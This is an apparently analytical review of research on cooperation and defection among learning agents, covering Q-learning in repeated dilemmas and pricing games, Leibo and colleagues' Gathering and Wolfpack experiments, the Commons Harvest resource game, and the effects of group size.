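Meylahn and Schäfer study pairs of learners that keep separate tables and never stop exploring. Such a pair eventually leaves every strategy, so the relevant measure is the share of time it spends in each. Their threshold for the discount factor rises with exploration. It is based on the idea that a strategy is fragile if the estimates for the two actions are close after some outcome, because a few unusual rounds can then reverse their order.

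They tested the threshold in simulations of 200 million rounds, using a score on which 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. The threshold scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up more than half the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the threshold, pairs spend a lot of time with one player exploiting the other, and they share the two roles equally. Being on the right side of the threshold therefore reduces mutual defection but doesn't necessarily produce steady cooperation.

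This also explains why Bertrand and colleagues are more optimistic about the same strategy. With very rare exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is a stable policy if the discount factor is above greed/(R − P), which for R = 4.5 is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. By the formula given earlier, win-stay, lose-shift is harder to leave than mutual defection only if the discount factor is above about 0.43. At a discount factor of 0.3, then, a pair with a shared table can learn to cooperate, while a pair with separate tables should spend most of its time defecting.

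More exploration can also help, if it weakens an entrenched preference for defecting. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study a game in which, while the environment is healthy, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. A single defection degrades the environment, and neither player then earns anything until it recovers, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening each round.

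These learners explore through a bonus for keeping their choices mixed, weighted by η (eta), rather than by making a random move with a fixed probability. The bonus makes a strong preference fade unless the preferred action keeps proving better. Once learning settles, the log-odds of cooperating equal the advantage of cooperating divided by η. If the other player hardly ever cooperates, that advantage is −1, so with η = 0.5 each player cooperates in about 12 per cent of healthy rounds. This is too little to preserve the environment, and defection persists.

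With η = 1.5, the same disadvantage of 1 would still leave each player cooperating about 34 per cent of the time. At that rate, a player who cooperates has a fair chance of keeping the environment healthy, which reduces the disadvantage to about 0.56 at a discount factor of 0.9. Both players then cooperate more, which reduces it further. Once both cooperate in more than about 48 per cent of healthy rounds, cooperating becomes the better action. All mixed starting policies led to cooperation at η = 1.5, compared with about half of them at η = 0.5. At much higher values, the bonus also weakened strong preferences for cooperating, and cooperation declined.

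The equations in this study leave out sampling noise, so the benefit can't come from the fluctuations that Barfuss and Meylahn describe. The studies reach different conclusions about exploration largely because their learners have different abilities and they measure different outcomes.

| Work | Outcome measured | Effect of more exploration | What the learner must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zhao | Time until competitive pricing | Ends collusion, but failed experiments delay this | Estimates that include the value of its best action |
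| Bertrand and colleagues | Whether cooperation appears within 2,000 rounds | Makes it less likely | Optimistic starting estimates, in a table shared with the opponent |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | Final rate of cooperation | Lowers it | Updates from small samples |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Share of time over 200 million rounds | Raises the discount factor that cooperation needs | Stored estimates whose order can reverse |
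| Geng and colleagues | Where learning ends from each starting point | Helps up to a point, then hurts | Preferences that build up with experience and fade |

None of this transfers easily to gridworlds. In their paper on stochastic games, Geng and colleagues caution that cooperation in a sequential dilemma takes a coordinated series of moves, which random low-level actions may disrupt. For example, a random left turn is not really an attempt to cooperate, and it may disrupt one already under way.

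### How much one surprise changes

The learning rate α determines how strongly a learner reacts to a single defection. For example, suppose two learners have no memory, ignore future rewards and choose whichever action has the higher estimate. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both learners start with Q(C) = 3 and Q(D) = 1, so both cooperate. One then tries D once and receives 5, which raises its estimate for defecting to 1 + α(5 − 1).

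- With α = 0.1, Q(D) rises to 1.4. This is still below 3, so the learner goes back to cooperating.
- With α = 0.6, Q(D) rises to 3.4, and the learner switches to defection.

The other learner received 0 in that round. With α = 0.1, its estimate for cooperating falls only to 2.7, so it continues to cooperate and the pair recovers. With α = 0.6, the estimate falls to 1.2, then to 0.48 after a second exploited round, and that learner starts to defect too. The player that defected first briefly returns to cooperation twice, but the fast pair is locked into mutual defection from the ninth round onwards, with no further exploration.

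If defection keeps yielding more, slow learning only delays the switch to it. Against a steady cooperator, a learner with α = 0.1 must try D seven times before its estimate exceeds 3. If ε is 0.1 and half of its random moves are defections, that takes about 140 rounds. The difference between fast and slow learning depends entirely on having a stored estimate that one experience can move by a larger or smaller amount.

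This fits the finding by both Bertrand and colleagues and Barfuss and Meylahn that small learning rates help cooperation. But small learning rates also slow learning. In the noiseless version of the shared-table learner, each phase takes about ten times as long when α is ten times smaller, and Barfuss and Meylahn warn that settings which make cooperation likely can also make it very slow to appear. Meylahn and Schäfer's threshold, by contrast, doesn't depend on α. The learning rate mainly affects how long a pair takes to reach its long-run pattern. For slow learners that explored rarely, the starting estimates could still matter after 200 million rounds.

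A smaller learning rate doesn't always preserve high prices for longer. With a discount factor of 0.75, Xu and Zhao found that lowering the learning rate first lengthened the time prices took to reach the competitive level, then shortened it sharply, then lengthened it again. A lower rate makes useful corrections smaller, but it also shrinks the false boost that a failed experiment gives to a low price. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, lowering the rate always lengthened the time to reach the competitive price.

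### Unequal learners and their designers

When two learners have different learning rates, which of them gains depends on the game. Suppose a learner with α = 0.6 faces one with α = 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma example. The fast learner tries D once and keeps defecting. The slow learner cooperates for 11 rounds before its estimate for cooperating falls below 1, and the fast learner collects 5 in each. Both then defect, so the fast learner's advantage is temporary.

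In Chicken, the slower learner does better. With the payoffs given at the start, a player gets 0 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for being exploited. If both players start with Q(D) = 3 and Q(C) = 1, both defect at first. After two rounds, the fast learner's estimate for defecting has fallen to 0.48, below Q(C), so it starts cooperating. The slow learner's estimate is still 2.43, so it keeps defecting and then gets 4 a round while the fast learner gets 1.

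*Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for players that adjust a continuous choice by following the gradient of their own costs. From the same starting point, unequal rates lead to a point where the slower player has lower costs than it would with equal rates. The paper tentatively suggests that it is better to be the slower player. Its guarantees apply only near a stable equilibrium, so they have little bearing on a short burst of exploitation like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both advantages differ from that of being the first to learn a skill, which can matter in a gridworld even when all agents have the same learning rate.

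Companies that use learning software can choose its settings with their rivals in mind. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models this choice as a game between two designers. Each designer picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values for each, which gives 1,000 possible learners and a million pairings. Each pairing plays a pricing game with seven prices for 40,000 rounds. The designers' payoffs are their average profits over the whole run, including the costs of exploration. The simulations run every pairing 40 times.

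In the only equilibrium, where neither designer could earn more by changing settings alone, both choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices fluctuate and average only slightly above the competitive level. The designers count every round's profit equally, yet each does best with a learner that gives little weight to the future. Such a learner has little to gain from keeping prices high now to earn more later.

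Other pairings would earn more for both firms, but at least one designer would then want to change its settings. Carissimo and colleagues find that some of the best joint outcomes pair a fast, far-sighted learner that explores a lot with a slow, short-sighted one that explores little, and the slow one earns more. This is consistent with the idea that slower learners earn more, but it doesn't show that the learning rate is responsible, because the two learners differ in all three settings. Much of the advantage may come from the fast learner's frequent random prices, which the slow learner can learn to exploit because it explores less.

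Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strongly collusive pricing requires designers to coordinate their settings. Their case is good for this one pricing game, but each learner saw only its rival's last price, and different settings might be more profitable for learners with more memory. The equilibrium also depends on designers comparing profits and revising their settings in response to each other, which happens outside the repeated game.

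## Scarcity, fear and greed in Gathering and Wolfpack

A firm in a pricing game can defect on its first move by choosing a lower price, but an agent in a gridworld may first have to learn how, for instance by practising its aim. Cooperation can take practice too. Leibo and colleagues examined both problems in a 2017 study that researchers often cite as evidence that scarcity and other incentives make agents fight or cooperate. The study also contains evidence about learning, because two of its three experiments changed the environment and the third changed the agents.

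### Apples, beams and prey

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. After an agent takes an apple, a new one appears in the same spot after a fixed number of steps (the respawn time), so the agents can't exhaust the supply, unlike in Commons Harvest. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed period (the removal time). Hitting a rival earns no points directly, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

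In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, chase prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone gets r_lone, and if both are within the radius, each gets the larger reward r_team. Leibo and colleagues explain the larger reward by saying that a lone wolf might lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can protect it.

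The agents are the independent Q-learners described earlier, with networks of two hidden layers of 32 units. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and chooses its action from its current view alone. It has no record of earlier attacks, so it can't follow grim trigger.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression in Gathering by counting how often an agent fired its beam, whether it hit or missed, and dividing by the time both agents were in the game. In Wolfpack, they measured lone hunting as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 0 if they always hunt together.

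### What changed when the environment changed

Agents in Gathering became more aggressive when apples took longer to reappear and when a hit removed a rival for longer. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always increased.

Longer removal times led to more conflict because they gave the agent that fired longer access to all the apples. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the cost of conflict, but that cost falls on the agent that has to leave.

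Both settings affect the value of an attack. Suppose an agent collects 0.1 apples per step while sharing with a rival and 0.2 when alone. Suppose also that it needs 10 steps to line up and land two hits, and collects nothing during that time. At the default discount factor of 0.99, the agent forgoes about 0.96 points over those 10 steps.

- With a removal time of 25 steps, the extra apples are worth about 2.01 points, so the attack pays.
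- With a removal time of 5 steps, they are worth about 0.44 points, so it doesn't.
- If apples reappear so fast that an agent collects no more alone than with a rival, the attack gains nothing, whatever the removal time.

In Wolfpack, a larger team bonus and a larger capture radius both led to more wolves per capture. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. Sometimes they found each other first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

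The effect of the bonus is easy to interpret, but the effect of the radius is harder. A larger radius makes it easier for two wolves to share a reward, because their timing can be less precise. It may also raise the measured count even if the wolves move exactly as before, which will happen if the count includes every wolf within the radius, as the reward does.

### Estimating the payoffs from trained policies

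Leibo and colleagues needed examples of cooperation and defection to find out which classic game each environment resembled. For Gathering, the cooperators were agents trained with plentiful apples and short removal times, and the defectors were trained with scarce apples and long removal times. For Wolfpack, the cooperators were trained with a large bonus and radius, and the defectors with a small bonus and radius.

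For each combination of settings, they then averaged the rewards from every pairing to estimate R, P, S and T, which make up an empirical payoff matrix. The same two groups of policies played under every combination, so differences between the matrices come from the environment and not from further learning.

Leibo and colleagues plotted each payoff matrix with fear on the horizontal axis and greed on the vertical axis, which separates Prisoner's Dilemmas (both motives) from Chicken (greed only) and the Stag Hunt (fear only). Some settings weren't social dilemmas, because neither motive was present or because mutual cooperation was no better than mutual defection.

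Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive agents, though they waste a lot of time, tend to take turns removing each other, so each has the apples to itself now and then. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets such a period, which makes S lower than P. In Wolfpack, all three classic games appeared, depending on the bonus and the radius.

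The choice of policies may have distorted some of the estimates. An agent trained with plentiful apples may be a poor example of cooperation where apples are scarce, because it never had to learn to share them efficiently. The partners in a test episode also may not have trained together. This probably matters more in Wolfpack, where two wolves that both learned to cooperate might still coordinate badly if one waits beside the prey and the other first looks for its partner.

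### What changed when the agents changed

In the third experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied three properties of the agents over a range of environments. The first was the discount factor. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more in both games. This is the opposite of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where patience makes cooperation possible. These agents can't punish past behaviour, and in Gathering an attack means less reward now but extra apples later. In the example above, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the loss from attacking to about 0.65 points and the gain from a 25-step removal to about 0.32, so an impatient agent does better by picking apples. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to attack.

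Leibo and colleagues give this explanation only for Gathering. The Wolfpack result is more puzzling, because waiting for a partner also delays a reward, so a patient wolf should be more willing to wait.

They also varied the batch, the store of recent experience from which each agent learns. The default batch held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, and the larger one held a million steps. Agents with the larger batch defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the other agent helps wolves coordinate, and that in Gathering it helps agents dodge the beam more than aim it. But a larger batch also contains older experience, from when the other agent behaved differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of older data.

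Network size had opposite effects in the two games. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

| Change | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack | Side changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower apple respawn | More | – | Game |
| Longer removal time | More | – | Game |
| Larger team bonus | – | Less | Game |
| Larger capture radius | – | Less | Game |
| Higher discount factor | More | More | Learner |
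| Larger batch | Less | Less | Learner |
| Larger network | More | Less | Learner |

The first four rows are incentive-structure findings by the two-part test, and the last three are learning-dynamics findings. But predicting the effect of a larger network requires knowing which game the agents are in. The effect of the discount factor also depends on the game, since it disappears when apples are plentiful enough.

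### When one strategy is harder to carry out

Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by the difference in difficulty described earlier. A larger network makes the harder strategy easier to learn. That strategy is defection in Gathering, because an attacker has to aim, and cooperation in Wolfpack, because the wolves have to coordinate.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiment compared only two network sizes, and the paper doesn't report whether agents with larger networks aimed better. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), which studies a regrowing resource, also compares agents with small and large networks, but neither comparison varies the difficulty of the task.

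Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, varied the difficulty of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reach the stag together get 25 points each, an agent that reaches a plant gets 2, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses 1. These rewards were the same in all eight versions, but the stag moved towards the nearest agent in four and at random in the other four. Agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time in all four versions with an approaching stag, but in only one of the four with a randomly moving stag. In the other three, they almost always settled for plants.

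One possible reason is fear of meeting the stag alone, a risk that Yasir and colleagues say is minimised by collecting plants. But the risk was small compared with the reward. With the stated rewards, hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts more than about 12 per cent of the time. Because the stag was hard to catch, two trained hunters actually earned less than the stated reward, between 8 and 15 points. Even in the hardest version, though, hunting was worthwhile if the partner hunted about 20 per cent of the time.

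Yasir and colleagues also trained a single controller that moved both agents to maximise their combined reward. Although it did not depend on a partner's choices, it did about as badly in the same three versions, which makes fear an even less likely explanation. The agents seem to have settled for plants mainly because hunting a randomly moving stag was hard to learn.

The agents' training history also mattered. In a separate run, plants were worth nothing for the first half of training and each step carried a small penalty. The agents learned to hunt, and they kept hunting much of the time after plants became worth 2 points again. Training 12 times as long and searching for better learning settings had no such effect. The difficulty that affects cooperation can therefore come from the game's rules, such as how the stag moves, or from the agents' earlier training.

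### Skill and willingness in language agents

A frozen language model can also lack the skill to carry out a strategy. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, put a 4-billion-parameter model into Clean Up. In one example, the agent faced west and fired its cleaning beam into the sand while the nearest waste lay to the north. Over 5,250 decisions, the model chose the cleaning beam 95.8 per cent of the time, never turned, and earned nothing. If cooperation were measured by cleaning actions, as Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by beam use, this agent would look almost perfectly cooperative.

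Mao and Perrault then let the model choose whole behaviours from a menu, such as cleaning a particular patch of waste, and had a program work out the individual steps. The frozen model still earned almost no reward in two of their three games, and it played competently only after they trained it.

Larger models do better, but sometimes still do poorly. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models in a gridworld with rooms and doors. The best model completed about half of its tasks unaided and all of them when a path-finding program suggested each move.

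In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to play Gathering. They could use ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming the beam, which removed most of the game's difficulty. One program divided the map among the agents and never fired. It came from a run in which the model received group statistics, such as how equally the agents shared the apples. Another program, from a run in which the model received only the average reward, also divided the map but chased and shot at rivals.

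Frozen models can therefore produce either strategy when aiming is easy. But all ten agents ran the same program, so the model that wrote it had no separate rival to exploit. The respawn time was also fixed at 25 steps, so the experiment did not test the effect of scarcity.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates skill from willingness to help, using a game with no movement. Ten copies of a model need information from one another to complete their tasks. Agents lose nothing by sharing, and all are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. When a program answered all requests, OpenAI's o3 reached 95 per cent of the best possible result. When a program made all requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15 per cent. The model could evidently do its own part of the work but often failed to help others.

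The method doesn't separate the two causes perfectly. o3-mini reached 50 per cent with no automation but only 17 per cent when a program made its requests, although automating part of its work shouldn't have made it do worse. Perhaps it answered requests differently because it received more of them. General capability did not predict the group's result across the eight models tested, so there is little reason to infer from the network-size finding that more capable language models defect more.

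### Is scarcity an incentive effect?

The scarcity result can reasonably be classified as an incentive effect. Leibo and colleagues changed the respawn time while keeping the learning rule the same, and aggression changed. Their payoff matrices also show that the same policies earned different amounts in different environments. Scarcity would therefore change the value of an attack even for an agent that does not learn.

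The experiments measured how trial-and-error learners behaved after long training. Even at the same respawn time, aggression also depended on the discount factor, batch size and network size. Scarcity also changes the learning problem, because slower respawn gives the agents fewer rewards to learn from. When apples are plentiful, agents have little reason to practise aiming, so they may be peaceful partly because they never learned to aim.

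The direction of the effect seems more robust than its size. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), a summary by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues for DeepMind, shows that aggression rose with scarcity for both small and large networks, and that the larger networks were more aggressive throughout. However, both used Q-learning, and a stronger test would vary scarcity for several quite different learning methods. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) applies another method to Gathering, but it keeps the respawn time at 40 frames and so doesn't vary scarcity.

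Scarcity seems to be an incentive effect whose size depends on the learner. The change in the value of an attack is the part most likely to carry over to other agents. A language agent would also attack more when apples are scarce only if it aimed to collect apples for itself, could work out the value of an attack, and could carry one out. Researchers have since tested scarcity on language models directly.

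### Habit and deliberation

Because Q-learning belongs to a class of methods that researchers use to explain how animals form habits, Leibo and colleagues say that their model addresses only cooperation that arises "by habit" and not through conscious deliberation. The DeepMind summary is less cautious and compares the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. These descriptions agree only if long practice leads a habit learner to a rational agent's choices. The effects of batch and network size suggest that practice often doesn't do this, since neither would matter to an agent that already knew its best policy.

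A language model can reason about the game before its first move. If the prompt gives the respawn and removal times, the model could attempt the calculation above and conclude that attacking would increase its reward. It could also consider how its rival will respond, which the Q-learners never do. Peaceful collecting earns more than mutual attack, so the model should collect peacefully if it expects the rival to make the same choice it does. If it thinks its choice won't influence the rival, the same payoffs favour attacking. Deliberation could therefore make a language model either more or less aggressive than the Q-learners.

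In games with stated payoffs, reasoning has often reduced cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-shot game in which four players can contribute to a shared fund. It contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent after 15 reasoning steps. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 16. The difference varied greatly between companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in all 100 trials without extended thinking and in 96 with it.

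Reasoning may also favour cooperation when the payoffs do. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice for each player and for the group. Three reasoning models cooperated every time, while models without explicit reasoning did not. The test was small, with one run per model in each condition, but it fits the idea that reasoning makes models follow the stated payoffs more closely.

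Models can still make very different first moves under the same rules. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in fewer than 3 per cent of first rounds, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in at least 99 per cent. No play had yet taken place, so the difference must come from the models' earlier training, including how it shaped their reasoning, rather than from habits formed during the game.

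Gathering is harder to reason about than any of these games because its rules don't specify the payoffs R, P, S or T. A model that deliberates before its first move would have to predict them from a description of the map, the apples and the beam.

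## Group size and depletion in the commons game

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues gave twelve learners a supply of apples that can run out, unlike the supply in Gathering. Later versions of their commons game are called Commons Harvest.

### Apples that need neighbours

The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of its spot.

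| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the game resets.

Suppose an empty spot has five apples near it. Picking one of them earns 1 point and lowers the chance of regrowth at the empty spot from 0.1 to 0.05, which doubles the average wait there. An agent alone on the patch bears the whole loss from that delay, but if twelve agents share the patch equally, the one that picked the apple bears a twelfth of the loss and keeps the whole point.

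The agents are independent Q-learners with the same default network size, discount factor and exploration schedule as those in Gathering. They can also fire a beam, but here a single hit removes a rival for a fixed 25 steps.

A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, with a policy close to the best possible, but twelve agents did not learn to hold back. However, the single agent played on a small map, where even random movement sometimes used up all the apples. The twelve played on a larger map, where one agent couldn't use up the apples but several easily could. The two cases therefore differ in map as well as number of agents. They show that Q-learning can find a sustainable policy when one agent bears all the consequences of overpicking, but not how many agents it takes for this to fail.

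### Three phases of training

Perolat and colleagues tracked efficiency (how many apples the group collects), sustainability (how late in the episode, on average, it collects them) and peace (how many agents are not serving a time-out). All three changed a great deal during training, although the rules stayed the same.

The first phase, "naïvety", lasted about 900 episodes. The agents began by moving at random and picking whatever apples they came across. This was inefficient, so apples stayed plentiful, and the group collected nearly as many as it ever would. The agents gained nothing from using the beam and soon stopped.

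In the "tragedy" phase, from about episode 900 to episode 1,500, the agents had all become good enough at finding dense patches of apples to strip them. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the group collected less than half as many as it had when acting at random.

"Maturity" began at around episode 1,500. The agents learned that when apples are scarce, hitting a rival leaves more for the attacker, and they gradually began doing so when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, because agents that have been hit out of play can't pick apples. Keeping three of the twelve agents out of play would take about one hit every eight steps and reduce the number of harvesters by a quarter.

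When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the same kind of learner frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended. The recovery therefore depended on the game allowing the beam, although the agents needed about 1,500 episodes to start exploiting it. The recovery also involved no restraint by the agents. *Gossip Agents* (2026) points out that the resource survives in this game because agents exclude their competitors.

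The outcome depended on how long the agents had trained. After 500 episodes, they were peaceful and the stock was plentiful. After 1,200, the stock had collapsed, and after 3,900 it was healthy again but attacks were frequent.

Later work suggests that the recovery is far from certain. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the collective reward of independent learners rose quickly to a peak, but by the end of training they left hardly any apples on the map. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues found that agents trained on their own rewards left less than one apple on the open map on average. Their mean return was 67, compared with 420 for agents trained on a shared reward.

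More training doesn't reliably help either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) doubled the training time for several kinds of learner whose rewards include concern for others. Most barely changed and one kept improving, but another collapsed into beam fights, so conflict can evidently waste the resource's potential as well as protect it.

### Different incentives under the same rules

Perolat and colleagues also used Schelling diagrams to estimate the incentives at different stages of training. They compared policies that used the beam ("taggers") with policies that didn't.

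With policies from episode 500, an agent following either policy earned less whenever another agent switched from tagging to not tagging. This is probably because an agent that doesn't tag others leaves more competitors in play.

With policies from episode 3,000, tagging earned more than not tagging no matter how many others tagged, so in equilibrium everyone tagged. The group would have earned the most if seven agents had refrained. Once more than five agents were refraining, each additional one helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers.

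The apples grew back by the same rule in both cases. The estimates changed because the agents' policies had changed, and "not tagging" described different behavior in an agent that had learned to strip a patch of apples.

Two more recent estimates for Commons Harvest also disagree. In the SocialJax diagram described earlier, an agent earns more reward by holding back than by defecting, as long as everyone else holds back. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found that defecting earned more however many others cooperated. The two teams used different maps and policies, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Either estimate may be wrong for an agent whose partners behave differently from the policies used.

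### The first agent to hold a territory

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map, drove the others away, kept a healthy stock of apples there and earned more than they did. The others depleted most of the remaining area. Inside its territory, the agent with the beam was in much the same position as the single agent on the small map, because if it overpicked, it would be the one left with fewer apples later.

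The next experiment gave all twelve agents the beam and compared four maps. Three had the same arrangement of apples but different walls: one entrance to each region, several entrances, or no interior walls. Rewards were more unequal where agents could more easily keep others out. The fourth map also had one entrance to each region, but in one region the apples were closer together and so grew back faster.

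To see whether an early lead lasted, the researchers followed the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes. On the basic single-entrance map, its advantage faded. On the map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up. There was no such advantage on the maps with several entrances or no interior walls.

A likely reason is that latecomers on the basic map could learn to hold another equally good region, while on the unequal map the best region was already taken, so being first mattered more there. All the agents had the same abilities, so which one got ahead depended on how learning unfolded.

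### What else changes when a group grows

Adding players to the commons game can change several things at once, so its results don't by themselves show that larger groups cooperate less. The effect on payoffs is easiest to see in a public goods game, where each of n players can contribute to a fund that is multiplied by M and shared equally. Each contributed unit therefore returns M/n to its giver. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) calls this quantity by its usual name, the marginal per capita return.

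With a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss per unit rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. In a group of two, the player gets back the whole unit and loses nothing by contributing, so there is no dilemma. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) gives the general condition for a dilemma as 1 < M < n, where M is the multiplier and n is the number of players.

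An experimenter could keep the giver's return at 0.5 among 64 players by raising the multiplier to 32. But if everyone contributed, each player would then get back 32 times their contribution instead of twice as much. So no multiplier can hold both the giver's return and the group's potential gain from cooperating constant as the group grows.

This may help explain why experiments with people have produced conflicting results. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, expected larger groups to cooperate more in a public goods game but less in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because the benefits of cooperation scale differently in the two games. They cite a meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments that found a moderate positive effect of group size.

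The effect of group size on incentives also varies in reinforcement-learning studies. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents on several games. In their public goods game, contributing becomes less rewarding as the group grows, because the multiplier stays at 1.2 and the contributor's return on each unit falls from 0.6 to 0.15. In their many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation becomes more valuable. Each of the n players gets n if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, so the gain from full cooperation over full defection rises from 1 to 7. A defector gets n + 1 if anyone else cooperates, and the cooperators then get 0, so the gain from being the only defector stays at 1.

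Adding agents to the same map also has a separate crowding effect, leaving fewer apples for each agent and causing more encounters between them. Christoffersen and colleagues found that Harvest with two agents was barely a dilemma because the map was wide enough for them to avoid each other. Enlarging the map and the apple supply along with the group would reduce crowding, but if agents kept sharing patches, each would still bear only a small part of the loss from its own overpicking.

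Large groups are often anonymous too, but they don't have to be. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) varied anonymity in Clean Up. Groups of people succeeded when they could identify one another and failed when they couldn't. Learning agents with a model of reputation showed the same difference.

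Finally, learning can become harder in larger groups. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions. They found that the range of settings in which learning settles down shrank towards zero as the number of players grew. However, the network results of Leonte and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the number of neighbours matters more than the total number of agents.

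### Experiments that add learners

Willis and colleagues varied the number of agents in Commons Harvest from one to seven on a single map. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes a policy. Total reward was highest with one agent. It remained good in all five runs with two to four agents and collapsed with five to seven.

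The agents joined one at a time, with 18 million steps of training at each stage, so the larger groups had also trained for longer. The extra training probably doesn't explain the collapse, because seven agents that had only trained alone also failed to cooperate when put together.

The researchers then changed the incentives but kept the map, the algorithm and the group size of seven the same. Each agent kept a fixed part of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. Performance recovered fully once each agent kept 29 per cent and gave about 12 per cent to each of the others, so the collapse was largely an effect of incentives.

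Even so, the seven agents together collected less than one agent had alone. When they shared all rewards equally, each would have earned more if one had followed the single-agent policy while the other six stood in a corner. Equal sharing had removed any conflict of interest, so such conflict can't explain the shortfall. Willis and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of coordinating when each agent learns independently.

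In Clean Up, the same team scaled apple growth and pollution with the number of agents, and performance did not collapse. The comparison with Commons Harvest suggests that this scaling may have helped, but the two games differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to scaling alone.

Group size during training can also have a lasting effect on how agents behave. In a five-player mushroom-gathering game, one kind of mushroom rewards only the agent that eats it. Another kind gives 2 points, shared equally among all players, and eating it makes more of that kind grow. Agents that trained in a group of five from the start ate almost only the first kind, although the shared kind would have earned them more in the long run. Agents that began alone and gained partners one by one, until they were playing the same five-player game, learned to eat the shared kind because the eater gets more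 of the 2 points in a small group.

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested much larger groups. Between 2 and 64 PPO learners chose how hard to fish, and the fish stock was scaled to group size. Each agent saw only its own previous effort and reward. An episode lasted 500 steps unless the fish ran out. The table shows results with the stock at 80 per cent of the level at which everyone could fish at full effort indefinitely.

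| Number of agents | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 500 steps |
| 32 | About 200 steps |
| 64 | 22 steps |

Under the model's growth equation, 64 agents all fishing at full effort would exhaust the stock in about 22 steps, so the largest groups seem to have learned no restraint. The average for 32 agents probably combines two very different outcomes, since three runs of 500 steps and five that collapsed after 21 steps would give exactly the reported figure for eight runs.

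Scaling the stock kept the number of fish per agent constant, but the incentive to conserve still weakened as groups grew. An agent that leaves a fish in the water can expect about half the benefit in a group of 2 and about one sixty-fourth in a group of 64. The collapse could therefore reflect weaker incentives, harder learning or both.

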